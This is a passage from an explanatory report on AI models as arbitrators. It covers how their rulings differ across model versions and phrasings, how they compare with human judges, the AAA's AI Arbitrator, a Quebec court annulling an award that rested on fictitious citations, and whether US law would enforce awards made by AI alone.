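Suppose a consumer has a $1,000 claim that is typical of these disputes and would receive the full amount if they won. Arbitration would cost each side $30. A risk-neutral consumer should accept any settlement above the claim's expected value minus $30, and a risk-neutral company should pay up to the expected value plus $30.

| Deciding model | Consumer wins | Expected value of the claim | Settlement range |
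| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 of 99 | about $30 | $0 to $60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 of 99 | about $140 | $110 to $170 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 99 | about $50 | $20 to $80 |

The settlement ranges for the two versions of Claude do not overlap. The consumer would accept no less than $110 under Opus 4.7, and the company would pay no more than $80 under Opus 4.8, so a $100 settlement would fail under either version. If the consumer expects Opus 4.7 to decide and the company expects Opus 4.8, they cannot settle.

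These figures apply to parties who know only the average results. If they could run the named model on their own case beforehand, they could probably predict the ruling, and the claim would be worth close to either $1,000 or nothing. A company that writes the arbitration clause could also test several models on old disputes and pick the most favourable. Ast and colleagues therefore suggest lists of approved models, disclosure of the model and version, and a right to object to the choice. Naming a version in the contract helps only while the developer still offers it.

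### Different choosers, different thresholds

The axioms apply to the preferences of a single chooser, so the change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 does not violate them. If both versions assigned a 60 per cent probability to Lemon being responsible for the card payment, a version with a threshold of 50 per cent would rule for the customer and one with a threshold of 75 per cent would rule for Lemon, even if each applied its threshold consistently.

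Ast and colleagues explain the changes in much the same way. In its written reasons, Opus 4.8 more consistently required claimants to prove their case from the documents and read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour. Written reasons may not reveal what caused a ruling, but these suggest that the goal was unspecified, because the instructions apparently allowed more than one view of how much proof a consumer needs. Stating how probable a claim must be to succeed might make the versions' rulings more similar.

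A platform that switches model versions can treat two customers with identical claims differently, even though each version is internally consistent. That is a good reason to control updates.

A panel of models would make the result depend less on any one model's threshold, but it would not remove a bias that they all share. It can also create an inconsistency that none of its members has. Suppose a consumer wins only if someone else made a payment and the exchange was at fault, and three models answer as follows:

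| | Someone else made the payment | The exchange was at fault | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | For the consumer |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | For the exchange |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | For the exchange |

Each model's ruling is consistent with its own answers. But a majority answers yes to each of the two questions, which means the consumer should win, while a majority also rules for the exchange. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. A platform that uses panels must decide in advance whether the models vote on the separate questions or on the final ruling.

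### One complaint in 36 styles

To detect incoherence in a single model, a researcher has to change only the description of the case. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, did this with US consumers' complaints about banks and other financial companies. Two OpenAI models each rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. The styles imitated writers who differed in age, education, social status and location.

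GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy such as correcting a record, and a payment. Jev is the decision model from the earlier framing test and returns probabilities instead of text. Priest set a threshold on its probability of a payment so that Jev awarded money as often as the GPT model it was compared with. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

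| System | Mixed results across the 36 styles | Awards money | Two versions get different monetary decisions | An award would be lost in another version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.6% of complaints | 8.6% | 3.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 22.9% of complaints | 11.4% | 6.3% | 28% |
| Jev | 10.0 to 12.6% of complaints | 8.6 or 11.4% | 2.6 to 3.3% | 11 to 19% |

The disagreement rates of 2.6 to 6.3 per cent are low partly because most complaints get no money in any version. When GPT-5-mini does award money, there is a 28 per cent chance that it would have awarded none for another version of the same complaint.

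Complaints in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status writers did slightly better, but the rate of monetary awards never differed by more than half a percentage point between the imitated groups. Comparing only group averages would therefore hide most of the inconsistency, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

### Was it really the wording?

A system could change its decision for reasons other than style, so Priest measured several of these reasons separately. For Jev, the table shows how much probability moved from one remedy to another between two scorings of a complaint.

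| Difference between the two scorings | Average shift in probability |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.1 percentage points |
| Reversed order of the three remedies | 5.8 percentage points |
| New wording, same type of writer | 9.1 percentage points |
| New wording, different type of writer | 9.2 percentage points |

Rewording the text changed the decisions more than reordering the options did, but varying the writer's apparent background made almost no further difference. The inconsistency therefore comes mostly from incidental features of the text.

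Random variation probably explains part of GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency. When Priest gave it the same texts on a later day, it chose a different remedy 2.8 per cent of the time, even at temperature 0. That figure also includes changes between no action and a non-monetary remedy, so it can't simply be subtracted from the 3.8 per cent.

The facts of a complaint did affect the systems' decisions. Priest edited 200 complaints to add a documented bank error with a financial loss, and made a second version in which the problem was the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often for the first version than for the second. Across the three systems, the effect of these edits was 49 to 387 times the largest effect of the writer's type.

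A different award would be justified if the rewriting had changed the facts, so Priest had two other models look for changes that could affect the remedy. Claude Opus 5.5 found them in 3.3 per cent of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7 per cent, but they rarely agreed on which rewrites were affected. In the 40 complaints they checked, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate fell only from 5.0 to 4.7 per cent when every rewrite flagged by either model was left out. Because the two checkers agreed so rarely, they may have missed other changes, which could explain some of the remaining 4.7 per cent.

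The remaining disagreement violates invariance. Many of the affected complaints were probably close to the system's threshold, where a small shift in probability can change the ruling. Similarly, the order of the options mattered most for portfolios of nearly equal value. At the threshold, both rulings have the same expected harm, but the complainant still gains or loses the whole payment.

The prompt also didn't specify how likely a bank error had to be before the GPT models should award money. It instructed them to be fair and impartial and gave the share of cases in which banks pay compensation, about 3 per cent.

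### Putting every complaint into plain English

Priest tried to remove the effect of style by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite each complaint in plain, polite, chronological prose before a system decided it. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's gap between education levels by 94 per cent and its gap between social classes by 87 per cent. But it reversed two of Jev's gaps, so complaints originally written in the younger and less educated styles did slightly better.

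Using three standard styles and taking a majority vote did not clearly make the decisions on individual complaints more consistent. The disagreement rate fell from 4.1 to 3.6 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and from 2.3 to 1.9 per cent for Jev.

Standardising had worked much better in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, where the prompts differed only in how they expressed one probability. A complaint can be put plainly in many ways, so two rewrites of it will still differ. The standardising model can also introduce errors. At least one of Priest's auditors found a material change of fact in 6.5 per cent of the standardised texts.

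### The same legal question twenty times

Some models gave different legal answers even when the text stayed the same. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 cases from US federal appeals courts in which the judges had split two to one. They had OpenAI's o1 summarise the facts and each side's best arguments and change the names. They asked three models 20 times about each case, at temperature 0, which party should win.

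Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave at least one conflicting answer on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4 per cent. The reasoning model o1, whose temperature was fixed at 1, did so on 14 of 50 questions. All of these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

The measure is also strict, because it counts a single dissenting answer in 20 the same as an even split. The results for GPT-4o mean that two randomly chosen answers to the same question would conflict between 4 and 23 per cent of the time. The cases were difficult by design, and the summaries were meant to present both sides equally strongly. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis, only differences in the weight given to each argument.

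An arbitrator who thinks the two sides have equally strong cases can toss a coin without violating expected utility theory. But Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge, James Shull, who had tossed a coin to settle a child custody dispute. Consistency with the theory is therefore not enough to make a procedure fair. If a model's answers vary randomly between runs, the losing party also has a reason to ask for another run, so a platform would have to limit each dispute to one run or fix the number of votes in advance.

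### GPT-4o and 31 federal judges

Human judges also respond to things that should not matter. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The case was an appeal against a war crimes conviction, not a dispute over money, but it tests the same ability to ignore irrelevant facts. The experiment varied whether an earlier judgment supported the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic. The sympathetic defendant regretted the war and worked for reconciliation, while the unsympathetic one showed no remorse and mocked the court.

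GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times. When the earlier judgment supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 replies about the sympathetic defendant and in 24 of 25 about the unsympathetic one. According to the published differences, the judges upheld it 40 per cent of the time for the sympathetic defendant and every time for the unsympathetic one. The judges' written reasons never mentioned sympathy. Like GPT-4o, the students mostly followed precedent and were not swayed by the defendant's character.

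With 31 judges and four combinations, each result for the judges rests on about eight people. Each judge decided only one version, so the experiment shows that sympathy influenced the group but not that any individual judge would have contradicted themselves. Sympathy may also have been relevant, since Posner and Saran point out that a judge might reasonably treat remorse as evidence about the defendant's state of mind during the war. GPT-4o also had less information than the judges, because the trial judgment was too long for it and it received a summary instead.

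GPT-4o ignored sympathy in the war crimes appeal but gave conflicting answers to 43 per cent of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions. In the appeal it could follow a clear precedent, whereas the questions came from cases on which experienced judges had disagreed. A model can be better than judges at ignoring one irrelevant fact and still be unreliable when the law leaves room for judgement.

### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

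The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a major arbitration provider, already offers a system called the AI Arbitrator. As Gorer explains in *AI Arbitration* (2026), it began with construction disputes that arbitrators decide from documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it and submit their claims and evidence. The system organises these, summarises the case and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can revise or reject it, and signs the final award. The AAA estimates that this saves 20 to 25 per cent of the time and 35 to 45 per cent of the cost of a traditional case.

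Gorer worries about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it contains errors. The draft could also act as an anchor. An arbitrator who would have awarded $80,000 might settle on $95,000 after reading a draft that proposes $100,000.

Human review can catch a wrong date or an invented clause, but it is not well suited to catching failures of invariance. The reviewer sees one draft based on one set of submissions. That draft may be reasonable and still not show that the system would have ruled the other way if the builder had described the same delay differently. The provider could check for this by running several paraphrases of each case and telling the reviewer when the results conflict. Priest's results suggest that a majority vote over the paraphrases would not be enough.

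### The award with invented citations

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitration award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), showing the legal risk of relying too heavily on AI. A care provider had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for 23 months in which it had beds available but received no payment. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the written notice of disagreement came nearly three years after the health authority's final refusal, and the agreement allowed only 90 days.

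To support this ruling, the arbitrator cited an article, three court judgments and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this was the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

The use of AI was not itself the legal ground. Quebec law lists the reasons for which a court may annul an award, and the court accepted that using AI is not one of them. It annulled the award because the arbitrator had not followed the procedure that the parties had agreed. Its reasoning had four steps:

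1. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision and reasons.
2. An arbitrator may use research assistants and similar help, but may not delegate the decision.
3. Every authority on which the arbitrator relied was fictitious, so it was more likely than not that the arbitrator had delegated the decision and failed to check the result.
4. The breach was serious, because the citations were central to the reasoning and a proper check might have changed the outcome.

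The health authority objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use. The court replied that civil cases require proof only on a balance of probabilities, and that anyone could see the citations led to unrelated decisions. It added that an award need not be set aside if the arbitrator used AI only slightly or on a less important point.

The arbitrator's conclusion may have been right. The court noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar deadline for giving notice in a real case. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator, who could also dismiss the claim.

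The judgment also shows how little courts protect parties against inconsistent awards. A Quebec court asked to annul an award may not reconsider the merits, so even a surprising or legally weak decision can stand. If an arbitrator followed the agreed procedure, the losing party could not overturn the award just by showing that the same system had decided an identical case the other way. Any test for consistency therefore has to come before the award.

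Saint-Arnaud (2026) reports in *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* that guidelines issued by Quebec's courts in September let judges use generative AI for supporting tasks, but not for reasoning, assessing evidence or deliberation.

### Awards without a human arbitrator

In the United States, legal scholars disagree about whether a court could enforce an award that an AI system made alone. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 lets the winner ask a court to confirm an award, which turns it into an enforceable judgment. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, argues that this does not extend to awards made only by AI, because "arbitrator" meant a human being in 1925 and courts should give a law's words the meaning they had when Congress passed it. The Act also lets courts annul awards for corruption or partiality, grounds that Evans considers hard to apply to software.

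The law professor Imre Szalai takes the opposite view, arguing that the Act is flexible enough to cover an algorithm if the parties knowingly choose one. The merchants who campaigned for the Act wanted quick and cheap ways to settle disputes, and the Act has always given parties wide freedom to design their own procedure.

Evans accepts that such an agreement can be a valid contract, just as two parties could agree to follow a coin toss or an astrologer. But on this view, the winner could not use the Act to have a court confirm the result, and would have to sue for breach of contract if the loser refused to pay. A $1,000 claim with a 14 per cent chance of success would then be worth less than $140, because a consumer who won might still have to pay for a lawsuit to collect.
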